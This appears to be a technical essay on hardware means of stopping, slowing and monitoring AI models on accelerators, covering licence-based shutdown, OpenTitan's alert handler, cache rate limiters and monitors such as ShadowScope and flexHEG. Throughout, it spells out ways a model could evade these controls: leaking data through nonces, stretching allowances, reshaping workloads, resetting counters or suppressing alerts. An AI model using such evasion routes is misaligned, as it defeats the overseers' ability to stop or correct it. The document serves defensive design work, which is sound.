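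| Interference | Result in the block |
|---|---|
| Drop or delay a nonce or a licence | The allowance gets no increase |
| Change the nonce on its way out | The licence does not match the block's nonce |
| Change the licence on its way back | The signature check fails |
| Send an old licence again | The licence does not match the new nonce |
| Send the licence to another block | The licence does not match that block's nonce |

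In every case the block adds nothing to its allowance, so the worst result is an unwanted stop. This leaves engineers with much less to protect. Petrie's licences need only the block and the authoriser to be trustworthy, whereas Forzani's trigger needs every device and program along the path to work.

The authoriser is the weaker of the two. If it signs every nonce it receives, a model can obtain as many licences as it wants. Petrie lists no upper limit on the allowance, so licences could also accumulate in advance unless the authoriser counted them. A model might deceive the people who approve licences, or break into the computer that holds the private key. Petrie doesn't specify how authorisers should decide, so it is unclear whether they would notice a dangerous model in time.

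The path can also leak data. Petrie estimates that the nonces total about 10 kilobytes per chip. That is roughly right for 1,000 blocks, but 10,000 blocks at 16 bytes each would need 160 kilobytes. Petrie notes that operators of data centres without an outside connection may worry about sending this data out. A model that controlled the microcontroller could smuggle out information in place of the nonces, and random-looking data would be hard to inspect. The blocks would not get valid licences, but the information would already have left.

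Petrie is mainly concerned with attackers who have the chip in their possession. The paper considers a secret billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 or more chips and, as a harder case, a government openly trying to do the same. Stop on silence suits this threat because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. The large number of blocks also mainly protects against people, who would have to glitch or physically edit thousands of separate circuits.

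The number of blocks matters less against a model that acts only through data, code and commands, because ten thousand copies of one RTL design all contain the same mistakes. If an unusual sequence of inputs could make one block accept a bad licence, the model could try that sequence on every copy. Blocks with truly different designs would help more.

A model could also write a workload that uses only parts of the chip outside the blocks' control, an attack that Petrie lists for people. A model that writes its own compute kernels could search for such a workload. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout and making sure that several blocks control every path for computation and data, but the paper does not demonstrate such an audit.

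### How quickly silence stops a chip

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection, if necessary by carrying the data on a storage device. But a long licence delays a deliberate stop. If the authoriser discovers a dangerous workload an hour after issuing a three-day licence, the chip can run for almost three more days. Three days at 1 GHz is about $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ cycles, while authenticating one of Forzani's triggers takes 1,376 cycles. Smaller licences would shorten the delay but need more frequent renewal, and O'Gara and colleagues list their size as an open question.

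Even the three days are approximate, because Petrie's allowance counts operations rather than time. A chip running at a tenth of its normal speed could make the same allowance last a month, so a model could save operations and use them long after the authoriser had stopped issuing licences. O'Gara and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by Petrie to count clock cycles instead, which are relatively easy to track and harder to tamper with. A cycle counter would keep falling while the chip was idle, so it would work almost like a time limit, as long as the model could not slow or stop the counter's clock.

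Silence can trigger a stop much faster when the regular message comes from nearby. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, has an alert handler that collects alarms from other parts of the chip and can start countermeasures through "escalation" channels. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes test messages, called pings, which check that the sources of the alarms are still active. The escalation channels carry pings as well. Comments in the source code, which TerosTechnology's *Entity* reproduces, explain that a receiver starts its countermeasure automatically if these pings stop for any reason. With four channels and the settings given there, each channel gets a ping at least once every

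$$4 \times (2 + 2) \times 2^{16} = 1{,}048{,}576 \text{ cycles}.$$

The receiver waits four times as long, 4,194,304 cycles, before it acts. At 100 MHz (a speed chosen for illustration), that is about 42 milliseconds.

This is the closest example in silicon. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC*, the first Earl Grey chip, built from the OpenTitan design, is already in mass production. But it is a small security chip rather than an AI accelerator, and its pings show only that the alert handler is working, which doesn't establish that an operator still approves of the workload. The receivers also start timing only after the handler starts sending pings, so if something prevented the handler from starting, silence would have no effect. Petrie's blocks avoid this gap because their allowance starts at zero.

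An AI accelerator could use both methods, with a stop command for speed and an expiring allowance as a backstop. A model that blocked the command would then delay the stop only until the allowance ran out. A trusted controller in the same rack could keep that delay short by renewing the allowance every second. The drawback would be more accidental stops. A large training job can depend on thousands of chips, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate of false alerts per chip could disrupt a cluster of that size.

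### The objection to built-in off-switches

In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), chief security officer David Reber Jr. writes that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the post followed a summons from a Chinese regulator over alleged security risks in NVIDIA's AI chips.

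Reber mainly argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. Whoever gained control of it could disable chips in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and other systems that people depend on. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government access through a store of keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access reduced users' trust.

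NVIDIA has a commercial reason to say this, since some of its customers' governments fear such a switch, but that does not make the argument wrong. Its objection to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent does not apply to a documented switch whose keys the chip's owner holds, but its objection to single points of failure does. Ma and Forzani also criticize full-chip shutdown as a single point of failure. They add that it interrupts harmless work on the same chip, which is one reason they prefer a partial slowdown. NVIDIA instead proposes software that the user controls, but such software offers little protection once a model has taken over the user's machine.

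The objection covers both getting around the switch and misusing it. Petrie's many independent blocks make the switch harder to get around, because an attacker who wanted to run an unlicensed chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. The blocks do little against misuse, because the same authoriser would normally control them all.

More blocks also mean more parts that can fail by accident. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that blocked legitimate use, and the chip needed all of them, about 1% of chips would fail. Petrie expects the testing methods that chipmakers already use for other components to control this risk.

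Split keys address misuse more directly. Petrie proposes a quorum, in which several independent parties have to cooperate to sign a licence. If any $m$ of $n$ parties can sign, a thief needs $m$ keys to issue licences, and $n - m + 1$ parties can shut down the chips by refusing to sign. With three of five, both numbers are three. If all five have to sign, theft becomes harder, but a single party can stop every chip by refusing or by losing its key. Because the chips stop without a licence, the choice of $m$ matters as much as the secrecy of the keys. Separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from any one theft.

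Long licences are also a partial answer. If someone cut the network or withheld approval, a hospital would have days to respond before its machines stopped, but a dangerous model would have the same days of warning. Long licences do not help if an attacker destroys every copy of the keys, which would disable the chips permanently, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places.

Ansari's review of 20 proposed mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), places hardware off-switches in the category "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The review is dated a week before Forzani's thesis. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states would not accept a switch that gave someone else power over their chips. Researchers have suggested sharing that power among several countries,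 but Ansari finds no detailed design or prototype of shared control over training runs. One open question is what should happen when a party does not respond.

Some related products and prototypes exist. Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a deployed licensing system, requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. It shows that a manufacturer can sell chips with licensed functions, but not that the lock would resist a determined attacker. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware Backed Compute Governance* describes a proof of concept that runs a model inside a protected area of an Intel processor, with an off-switch that the model's user cannot remove. The prototype ran on CPUs, and the institute says it is not necessarily deployable as it stands, partly because of performance.

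An operator who controls the building can also cut the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers disconnecting a whole data centre, including its backup supply, or only certain chips or servers. Disconnecting everything would also stop any important non-AI work in the building. A manual breaker needs no cryptography or change to the chip, and a model cannot close it again through software. But it doesn't help if the chips have been stolen and moved elsewhere, or if the operator refuses to cut the power.

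## Rate limiters that the workload cannot reset

An operator who is only suspicious of a model may hesitate to stop the whole chip. A rate limiter slows the chip instead, which leaves time to investigate. Unlike a shutdown circuit, which can stay separate from the workload until someone needs it, an active rate limiter handles the workload's data on every cycle. The isolation therefore has to let the model's traffic through the circuit without letting the model change the limit.

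Ma, Forzani and their Princeton colleagues Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff designed four such limiters for a GPU. All four slow data movement and leave the arithmetic units unchanged, because changing those units would cost more and also slow every other workload.

### Four ways to slow the memory

Three of the circuits act on the L2 cache, which has 40 banks in the A100 that the team modelled. The first reduces the space that the cache can fill. Each piece of data can go into any of 16 slots, called ways, in its bank, and a mask blocks new data from some of these ways. The second delays each request by a set number of cycles before it enters the cache. The third limits how often each bank can send a response to the compute units.

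The fourth circuit limits access to shared memory, the small, fast memory inside each compute unit. This memory has 32 banks, each of which can normally serve one access per cycle. The circuit divides the banks into groups and lets only one bank in each group respond per cycle. With groups of eight, the memory can serve at most four accesses per cycle instead of 32. Malek (2026) designed and evaluated this mechanism in RTL in *The AI Kill Switch*. Because it works inside each compute unit, an operator could slow some units and leave others at full speed.

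In all four designs, the signal `level_sel` selects the depth of the cut. A new level takes effect within a cycle, or on the next request in the delay circuit.

### The response limiter, cycle by cycle

The cap on responses has three parts: a counter, a one-bit credit and a buffer that holds one response. The counter advances by itself and issues a credit every $C$ cycles, where `level_sel` determines $C$. A response can leave only if the buffer contains one and a credit is available, and sending it uses up the credit. Here is a simplified version of the logic, with $C$ written as `interval`:

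```
assign send = credit && buffer_full;

always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)                     begin count <= 0; credit <= 0; end
  else if (count >= interval-1)  begin count <= 0; credit <= 1; end
  else begin
    count <= count + 1;
    if (send) credit <= 0;
  end
```

With $C = 4$ and a workload that always has another response waiting, the circuit behaves like this:

| Cycle | Counter | Credit | Buffer | Sent |
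|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A | – |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | A | – |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | A | – |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | A | A |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | B | – |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | B | – |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | B | – |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | B | B |

While response A waits in the buffer, the cache has to hold back response B. If the workload is idle when a credit arrives, the credit stays at 1 until a response needs it. Two responses can then leave on consecutive cycles, one with the saved credit and one with the next. The credit is a single bit, so the workload can never save more than one. In any $K$ consecutive cycles at a fixed level, a bank therefore sends at most

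$$1 + \left\lceil \frac{K}{C} \right\rceil$$

responses. With $C = 8$, that is 126 responses in 1,000 cycles, whatever the workload does.

The circuit is cheap. A counter with eight values needs 3 bits, the credit needs 1, and the buffer needs 256 to hold a whole response. Each bit takes one flip-flop, the basic storage cell of a register, and there is one limiter per bank:

$$(3 + 1 + 256) \times 40 = 10{,}400 \text{ flip-flops}.$$

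The buffers account for more than 98% of this. The counters and credits, which set the rate, use 160 flip-flops across the whole cache, so an engineer has little state to verify.

Ma and Forzani also count the flip-flops in the other circuits. Eight levels of way masks need $16 \times 8 \times 40 = 5{,}120$ flip-flops, and the shared-memory circuit needs none because it consists only of gates. These counts leave out the gates and the wiring that carries `level_sel` to every bank.

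The figure for the delay circuit, 10,680, looks too low. It covers one buffer and one 11-bit counter per bank, for delays of up to 1,600 cycles. A single buffer can delay only one request at a time, so at the maximum delay, a bank could accept only one request every 1,600 cycles. That would severely limit bandwidth and probably slow every memory-intensive workload. In the simulations, however, added latency hardly affected one of the two main workloads, which suggests that the simulator delayed many requests in parallel. A circuit that did the same would need more storage.

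### The traffic and the setting

In the code above, the next value of `count` depends only on `reset`, `interval` and the current value of `count`, so nothing the workload sends can restart it. The supervised program could postpone the watchdog timer described earlier with a write. `credit`, `buffer_full` and `send` must still depend on the workload's requests, because the circuit exists to regulate them.

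An engineer who put every signal in the limiter on the protected list would immediately get a correct but useless report of illegal influence. The protected signals are the ones that determine the setting, namely `level_sel`, `interval` and `count`. The model can control the traffic signals, as long as the bound on responses holds for every traffic pattern.

AXI-REALM, the bus regulator by Benz and colleagues, has the same division and already exists in silicon. A device's traffic uses up its data budget for the current period, and the hardware disconnects the device when the budget runs out. Only the end of the period renews the budget, so a device can't get more by sending more traffic. Configuration registers set the sizes of the budget and the period, so a device that could write to them could give itself any budget.

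A small circuit called a bus guard protects the registers. After a reset, it blocks all access until one device claims ownership, then allows access only by that device or a successor to which the owner hands control. The guard takes up about the area of 261 simple logic gates. It identifies devices by the label on their transfers, so it works only if a trusted device makes the first claim and no other device can use the same label. Because the guard only controls which device has access, a model might still change the budget through an owner that carries out the driver's requests.

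### What could reach the level-select signal

Ma and Forzani argue that a model could not get around the limits because software has no path to the circuits, but they assume there is no such path and don't verify it. The paper contains no information-flow analysis or formal proof, and it does not specify the logic that drives `level_sel`. Someone has to be able to change the level, and whatever connection they use is a path that a designer has to protect.

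The circuits reuse well-understood mechanisms, which makes them easier to build and test, but on existing chips software controls those mechanisms. The way mask, for example, resembles the one in Intel's Cache Allocation Technology. On Linux, system software sets Intel's mask by writing to a file, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *User Interface for Resource Control feature (resctrl)* (2016), and memory-bandwidth limits work similarly. A GPU designer who copied the whole mechanism, including its register, would let an agent with administrator rights change the setting.

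GPU drivers offer comparable controls. The functions in NVIDIA's *Device Commands* let an administrator lock a GPU's clock to a chosen range or lower its power limit. An operator could use these functions today to slow a suspicious workload, but an agent with the same rights could undo the change with one call. Reloading the driver also returns the clock to its default.

Firmware is another possible path, since the small processors that manage power on NVIDIA's GPUs might be able to write to the level register. The Linux kernel documentation describes these processors in *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*.

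Power management could also influence the level without a deliberate request. According to NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons*, the hardware cuts the core clocks by a factor of two or more when the chip is too hot, draws too much power, or receives an external slowdown signal, such as one from the power supply. A designer might reasonably let the same logic drive `level_sel`. The workload could then change the level by changing its power draw.

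This is harmless if other logic can only make the limit stricter. Let $\ell_T$ be the level that the trusted inputs require and $\ell_M$ the level that any other source requests, with higher numbers for deeper cuts. If the circuit applies

$$\ell = \max(\ell_T, \ell_M),$$

then $\ell \ge \ell_T$ whatever the model does. This is the OR gate from earlier, extended from two levels to eight, so a model could tighten the limit but not loosen it.

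The rule works only if a deeper cut always slows the workload at least as much as a shallower one, which is not guaranteed. Ma and Forzani also tried to shrink the cache by reducing its number of sets, the groups of ways that an address selects. They rejected this method because performance did not fall steadily. Each change also altered how addresses mapped to sets, and some mappings were much less balanced than others.

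After a reset, AXI-REALM starts with regulation off and leaves traffic unlimited until a privileged device configures it. That is convenient for an embedded system, but in a limiter meant to contain a model, anyone who could reset the chip could lift the limit. A fail-safe default would start at the strictest limit and relax it only on a trusted input, perhaps an authenticated trigger or a usage allowance like those in the previous section.

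None of this can be added to chips already in use. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) roughly estimate that chips with built-in safeguards would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. Until then, operators can slow a GPU only with controls like NVIDIA's clock lock.

### How much the circuits slow a model

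Ma and Forzani tested the effect of each cut in Accel-Sim, a simulator that models a GPU cycle by cycle, configured to resemble an A100. They used two matrix multiplications typical of language models. One represents prefill, in which the chip processes all the tokens of a prompt together. The other represents decode, in which it generates new tokens one at a time for each request. They cut each resource in steps to one eighth of its normal amount, or raised the latency to eight times its normal value. Performance is the inverse of running time, so a loss of 80% means the same work takes five times as long.

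| Circuit at its deepest cut | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cache ways | 80% | 3% |
| Added cache latency | 3% | 80% |
| Cap on cache responses | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% |

The first two rows differ because the phases use data differently. Prefill uses the same data many times, so a smaller cache forces the chip to fetch it repeatedly from main memory. Prefill also gives the chip plenty of arithmetic to do while it waits, so a longer delay slows it less. Decode does little arithmetic per piece of data, so the delay slows it more, but it reuses so little data from the cache that a smaller one hardly matters.

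To estimate the effect on whole models, the team added up the simulated times of the main operations in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, and found similar trends. They left out minor operations and the gaps between operations, and approximated DeepSeek's unusual attention method by scaling results from another attention method. For the longest prefill operations, they simulated the first two billion instructions and extrapolated the rest, which matched full runs to within 5%.

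They also tried the cuts on six GPU programs unrelated to language models. Most slowed down far less than the targeted workload. The exception was a physics-style calculation that relies on shared memory, when the team reduced the number of ports. Disabling whole compute units slowed nearly everything.

All the performance results come from simulations of a chip like the A100, a 2020 design. Ma and Forzani expect the trends to hold on newer GPUs, but say the exact losses and the ranking of the circuits may change. The simulations also measure how fast a model runs, not what it can accomplish. A model that takes five times as long to plan a cyberattack may still complete it, although people would have more time to notice.

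### How quickly a limit takes hold

The level changes in one cycle, but the workload takes longer to slow down. In the prefill test, the team waited until the multiplication was running at a steady rate and then applied a cut. Performance stabilised within about 5,000 cycles for shared-memory ports, 5,000 to 7,000 for the response cap and 80,000 for cache ways. At the A100's 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds (the paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake). All of these are fast enough for an operator. The team could not measure a response time for decode this way, because the extra waiting appeared mainly as a long tail at the end of the run.

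A cut in cache ways takes longest to take effect because the mask only blocks new data. Data already in the masked ways stay there, and the workload can still use them. This hardly matters for a large multiplication, which soon moves on to other data. But a workload that kept returning to the same data could keep using the masked ways and avoid some of the cut's effect, even with the mask secure and set correctly. Clearing the masked ways would prevent this, but Ma and Forzani left that step out to keep the circuit simple.

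### A workload that changes shape

A model that controls its own software can choose what kind of work to give the chip. If a limiter causes a loss $s(w)$ on workload $w$, the loss that an operator can count on is the smallest one available to the model:

$$\min_w s(w).$$

Even if the model could choose only between the two multiplications in the tests, the minimum loss of performance would be 3% for cache ways, 3% for latency, 19% for the response cap and 17% for shared-memory ports. The most powerful of these cuts are the easiest to avoid. Slowing the clock of the on-chip network to one eighth has a much higher minimum, since it reduced performance by 87% in prefill and 59% in decode. Ma and Forzani set clock speeds aside because changing them affects other workloads as well. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the chip's other users, but a limiter that affects only one kind of work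 leaves a model free to do another kind.

The model has limited freedom. It must generate tokens to answer a prompt, for instance, but it may be able to choose how many requests to process together, which changes the shape of the matrices. The team varied one matrix dimension from 128, typical of decode, to 4,096, typical of prefill. Added latency worked best at the small end and the other three cuts worked best at the large end, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024. If an operator added latency to slow text generation, a model could regain part of its speed by running more copies of itself in each batch.

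Applying several cuts together would help. If two cuts each halved performance and acted independently, together they would leave a quarter of it. Most pairs in the simulations left more performance than multiplying their separate effects would give, because once one part of the chip is the bottleneck, slowing another part adds less. A few left less. In prefill, for example, a smaller cache sent more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory as well had a larger effect than it would have had alone. The team suggests combinations for workloads near the crossover but reports no combined results at those sizes.

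A model could also rewrite its compute kernels to suit the resources that remain. Ma and Forzani argue that this would gain little, because the kernels they tested already divide their work efficiently and the scarce resource would still limit them. They did not test this by having a person or an agent try to recover the lost speed. They would count it as a success if the model switched to a smaller version of itself, since the limit is meant to make the model less capable.

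An operator must know what the chip is running to match the cut to the workload. Ma and Forzani mention that a circuit on the chip could classify the model's behaviour and trigger the cut. This would remove the need for an outside command, but the model's own signals would then influence `level_sel` by design.

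## Monitoring circuits that must read the model

A circuit that evaluates a model's behaviour has to read signals the model controls. If it satisfied noninterference, it would give the same verdict on every workload and would be useless. It needs a weaker rule, under which the model can affect the verdict only through its behaviour.

### Endorsement

Like the thermal cut-off described earlier, a monitor needs an endorsement, which is a documented exception to noninterference. The designer lists the exact signals through which the model's behaviour may affect the monitor's verdict and forbids every other path from the model to the verdict.

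Written out, the rule looks much like noninterference. Let $o(k)$ be the value that arrives through the endorsed signals at cycle $k$, and $v(K)$ the verdict at cycle $K$. Compare two runs that start from the same state and have the same trusted inputs, while the model-controlled inputs may differ. Then

$$\forall K: \quad \big(\forall k \le K:\ o(k) = o'(k)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; v(K) = v'(K).$$

If the monitor observes the same values in both runs, its verdicts must agree, whatever else the model did on the chip.

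Suppose a circuit raises an alarm when it counts more than 1,000 data transfers in a period. A model can avoid the alarm without breaking the rule by making only 999 transfers, because it has to restrict its behaviour to do so. It would break the rule if it raised the limit to a million, because the same count could then produce a different verdict. An information-flow check can't determine whether 1,000 is a sensible limit.

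The endorsement should cover as little as possible, which here means only the wire that reports each transfer. If the designer endorses the whole counter and software can reset the transfer count to 0, the model can make any number of transfers and keep resetting the count to hide them. The signal that clears the count should be on the protected list.

So do most other parts of the monitor, since the model needs no influence over them beyond what the verdict itself carries:

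| Part of the monitor | What a model could do if it controlled this part |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | Raise a limit above anything it plans to do |
| Configuration | Switch the monitor off or point it at a harmless signal |
| Clock and reset | Freeze the monitor or erase its counts |
| Alarm wire | Hold the wire at "no alarm" |
| Response | Cancel the stop that follows an alarm |

### Three places to put a monitor

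A monitor that reads more of the model's data can detect more, but it also exposes more of its logic to inputs the model chose.

**Separate cores.** On an ordinary server, supervising software and the program it supervises take turns on the same processor cores. They share caches and other internal circuits, where each can leave traces that reveal its activity to the other. In the Guillotine sandbox, Mickens and colleagues give each its own cores. Hypervisor cores run only the supervising software, and after start-up, model cores run only the model's code. Each group has its own caches and memory, and no bus connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory.

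Private buses run in the other direction and let a hypervisor core pause a model core, inspect or change its state, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. The hypervisor core can also stop the model from adding new executable code to its memory. Another private bus lets the hypervisor core read and write the memory of halted model cores.

The model's own way to send data to a hypervisor core is a region of shared memory, which carries the device requests mentioned earlier. After writing a request there, a model core raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the hypervisor core pause its current work. If the request is reasonable, the hypervisor core operates the device itself and puts the result in the shared region. A flood of interrupts could keep the hypervisor core permanently busy, so the hardware limits their rate. (The hypervisor core also takes in model data when it inspects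 a halted core, but it chooses when to do so.)

This layout removes the model's direct access to the monitor's memory and settings. The supervising software still has to interpret requests whose content the model controls, and a bug in that software could give the model control of a hypervisor core and its private buses. Another limitation is that the split applies to the host's processor cores, while GPUs do most of the model's computation.

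*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which puts an AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" in one tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the traffic in both directions. It could confirm claims about how the chip is used, or enforce rules such as a limit on the computation used to train one model.

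In the version that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions for the accelerator pass through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. Model data enters the monitor through this buffer. Because nothing can reach the accelerator any other way, the monitor's designers don't need to understand or trust the accelerator's internals.

The drawback is the amount of traffic. An H100 exchanges about 128 gigabytes per second with the host over PCIe, 900 with other GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink, and 3,000 with its own main memory. An interlock may also have to encrypt what passes through it, which Petrie and Aarne put at about 75 operations per byte. For the NVLink traffic, that amounts to

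$$\frac{900 \times 10^9 \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3.4\%$$

of the H100's peak rate of 8-bit operations. The same estimate gives 0.5% for PCIe and 11% for main memory. One cheaper option is to build the interlock into the network card, which operators can replace without changing the accelerator. But the closer a monitor is to the network, the less it learns about what happens inside each chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single accelerator may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications, so the guarantee processors on many chips would have to combine their records.

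The rules in the guarantee processor can change only if enough members of a fixed group of stakeholders approve, which would keep a model from loosening its own limits. The enclosure mainly protects against people, including governments, who physically possess the chip. The software on the guarantee processor is the main weak point against a model, because it has to interpret whatever appears in the buffer. An existing prototype avoids much of this problem by measuring the accelerator's power use, a far narrower but less informative channel.

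**Counters inside the GPU.** *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) monitors compute kernels with performance counters, which record events such as executed instructions and memory reads. It first runs a trusted kernel and stores the counts as a reference. If a later run of the same kernel produces a very different pattern, something has probably tampered with the kernel.

They tested a software version on two NVIDIA GPUs against four kinds of attack. The software detected an average of 96% of attacks that redirected a kernel to malicious code, and wrongly flagged 9% of normal runs. For attacks that skipped part of a neural network, the figures were 95% and 2%. The worst false-positive rate was 25%, for a sorting program whose kernels finished so quickly that the software collected fewer than 20 readings from each.

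The team then designed a hardware version, ShadowScope+, that samples faster. Each compute unit has eight 32-bit counters. At the end of each sampling window, the unit sends their values over the on-chip network to a circuit called the validator. The validator adds up the counts from all active units and subtracts the reference values. If the difference is too large, the validator signals the GPU to stop the kernel. In simulation, the design slowed programs by 4.6% on average and 9.2% at worst, and added about 0.03% to the chip's area. The simulated GPU was an old NVIDIA design with only 15 compute units.

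Here the model's data enters the monitor as samples of 36 bytes, each holding eight counts and a timestamp. The validator only adds, subtracts and compares these numbers, so a model can't send it a malformed request. The rest of the path is less secure. Almusaddar and colleagues assume that attackers cannot tamper with the counters or the data they produce, but several parts of the design would need protection before that assumption held against a model:

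- Registers that firmware can write to select the events that each counter records.
- The validator loads its reference values from the GPU's main memory, which the workload also uses.
- The samples travel in the spare capacity of a shared network, so a workload that filled the network might delay them.

The method also needs a trusted run for comparison. It is suited to catching an outsider who hijacks a known kernel, but a kernel that a model has just written has no reference. An operator would have to refuse such kernels or have someone trustworthy approve each one and record a reference run. In the software version, the monitored program also marks where each kernel begins and can indicate which reference applies. A model that wrote the program could therefore choose which reference its kernels are compared with.

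When the validator detects a deviation, it also notifies the CPU through the GPU's driver. An agent with administrator rights could discard that message. A monitor's alarm needs to reach whatever responds to it without depending on software the model may control.

### How OpenTitan carries an alarm

The alert handler in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, provides such a route. According to OpenTitan's *Alert Handler Technical Specification*, it exists for cases where an attacker has compromised the chip's processor or the processor has stopped responding. When a detector finds something wrong, the alert first causes an interrupt so that software can deal with the problem. If software doesn't, the hardware responds by itself.

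Alerts are events that should never happen in normal operation, such as corrupted data, forbidden operations on a cryptographic block, or a voltage or temperature outside the expected range. OpenTitan's documented configuration has 64 alert sources. Each source sends one bit of information, so alerts are the narrowest of the channels described here.

**Paired wires.** Each alert travels on two wires that must carry opposite values:

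| First wire | Second wire | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No alert |
| 1 | 0 | Alert |
| 0 | 0 | Fault |
| 1 | 1 | Fault |

A break in a single wire could look the same as "no alert". With a pair, a fault that forces one wire to the wrong value makes both wires carry the same value, and the receiver raises an alert about the fault. Two more pairs run back from the alert handler to the source, one for acknowledgements and one for tests.

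A source repeats its alert for as long as the problem lasts and waits for an acknowledgement each time. An attacker could block the repeats by tampering with the acknowledgement wires, but the first alert still gets through because the alert handler acts on the first change of the alert wires, before the exchange is complete.

**Random tests.** An attacker who holds both alert wires in the "no alert" position would not trigger the check for equal values. The alert handler therefore tests its lines with pings. It changes the test pair of one source, and that source must answer on its alert wires. The alert handler raises its own alert if no answer arrives within a set time or if an answer arrives without a ping.

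The timing is random, because an attacker who could predict the next test might restore the line just for that moment. A circuit that generates pseudo-random numbers chooses a wait of between 4 and 65,535 cycles, or about 32,770 on average. Tests alternate between the alert lines and the lines that carry the response. If each of the 64 alert lines is equally likely to come next, the average time between tests of any one line is

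$$64 \times 2 \times 32{,}770 \approx 4.2 \text{ million cycles},$$

or 42 milliseconds at 100 MHz. (One passage in the documentation gives a few microseconds between tests, which doesn't fit these numbers.)

A model that acts only through software cannot cut a wire or hold it at a fixed value, so paired wires and random tests mostly guard against faults and against people who help the model. The model could instead interfere through the settings that determine what happens after an alert.

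Firmware assigns each alert to one of four classes. Each class has a counter that stops at its maximum instead of wrapping to 0, so a large number of alerts cannot reset the count. When the count passes a threshold, an escalation of up to four phases begins for that class. By default, each phase activates one of four escalation signals. The chip's designer decides what these signals do.

OpenTitan's documentation includes an example with a threshold of 15 and phases of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 cycles. Here is how an alarm would travel through it, with a voltage sensor as the source:

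1. The sensor detects an abnormal voltage, and its two alert wires swap values.
2. The alert handler records the source, adds 1 to the class counter and sends the processor an interrupt.
3. The processor has crashed, or an attacker controls it, so nothing deals with the cause. The sensor repeats its alert, and another source in the same class may add more.
4. The count reaches 15. The next alert, the sixteenth, triggers the escalation.
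5. Phase 0 begins one cycle later, and the other phases follow without any further alert.

If the four signals have the effects that OpenTitan lists as examples, the sequence at 100 MHz is as follows (ignoring a few cycles of delay):

| Phase | Cycles since the escalation began | Time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | An interrupt that software cannot switch off |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 microseconds | Lower the software's privileges |
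| 2 | 11,000 | 110 microseconds | Erase secret data |
| 3 | 111,000 | 1.11 milliseconds | Reset the chip |

The reset therefore comes about a millisecond after the sixteenth alert. If no signal reset the chip, then after phase 3 the class would enter a final state that only a reset can end. A designer who wants a faster response can have a class escalate immediately and put the strongest measure in phase 0. According to OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*, the signal can then reach its receiver in as little as four cycles.

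Each escalation signal also travels on a pair of wires. A one-cycle pulse is a test, and a longer pulse is a real command. If the two wires carry equal values, the receiver starts its countermeasure immediately, without waiting for a command, because a real command might no longer get through.

A receiver also acts if the tests stop arriving. To detect this, it needs a firm upper limit on the time between tests, so the alert handler tests the escalation lines in a fixed order and randomises only the wait between tests. Software can switch the tests on but not off. The receivers share a clock with the alert handler so that both measure time the same way.

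Stopping the shared clock would freeze both the alert handler and the receivers' timers. OpenTitan assumes that software can't stop this clock. For attacks on the clock itself, the project recommends separate wires that run directly from the critical detectors to the strongest countermeasure and work without a clock.

### Lock bits

Firmware has to be able to write the alert handler's thresholds and other settings at start-up. Anything that controls the processor later could use the same registers to weaken them. A lock bit closes this route. Once software sets it, the hardware ignores further changes to the settings it covers until the next reset. A simplified version looks like this:

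```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset) begin
    locked    <= 0;
    threshold <= 0;
  end else if (write) begin
    if (addr == 8'h20 && data[0])  locked    <= 1;
    if (addr == 8'h24 && !locked)  threshold <= data;
  end
```

Software can set `locked` to 1 by writing to address 20. Only the reset branch can return it to 0. While `locked` is 1, a write to address 24 has no effect.

A tool that traces connections would still report a path from `data` to `threshold`, and the path is real before the lock closes. The useful property is conditional, and an engineer can state it as an assertion:

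```
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
                 locked |=> $stable(threshold));
```

If `locked` is 1 on one tick, `threshold` must have the same value on the next tick, unless a reset intervenes.

OpenTitan stores its locks as write-enable bits that start at 1 and that software can change to 0 to lock a setting. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* lists a separate bit for each alert, and others for the four alert classes and the test timer. OpenTitan's *alert handler testplan* includes random register accesses to check that locked settings become read-only. These tests cover only the accesses they make, so they do not prove that there is no other way to change the settings.

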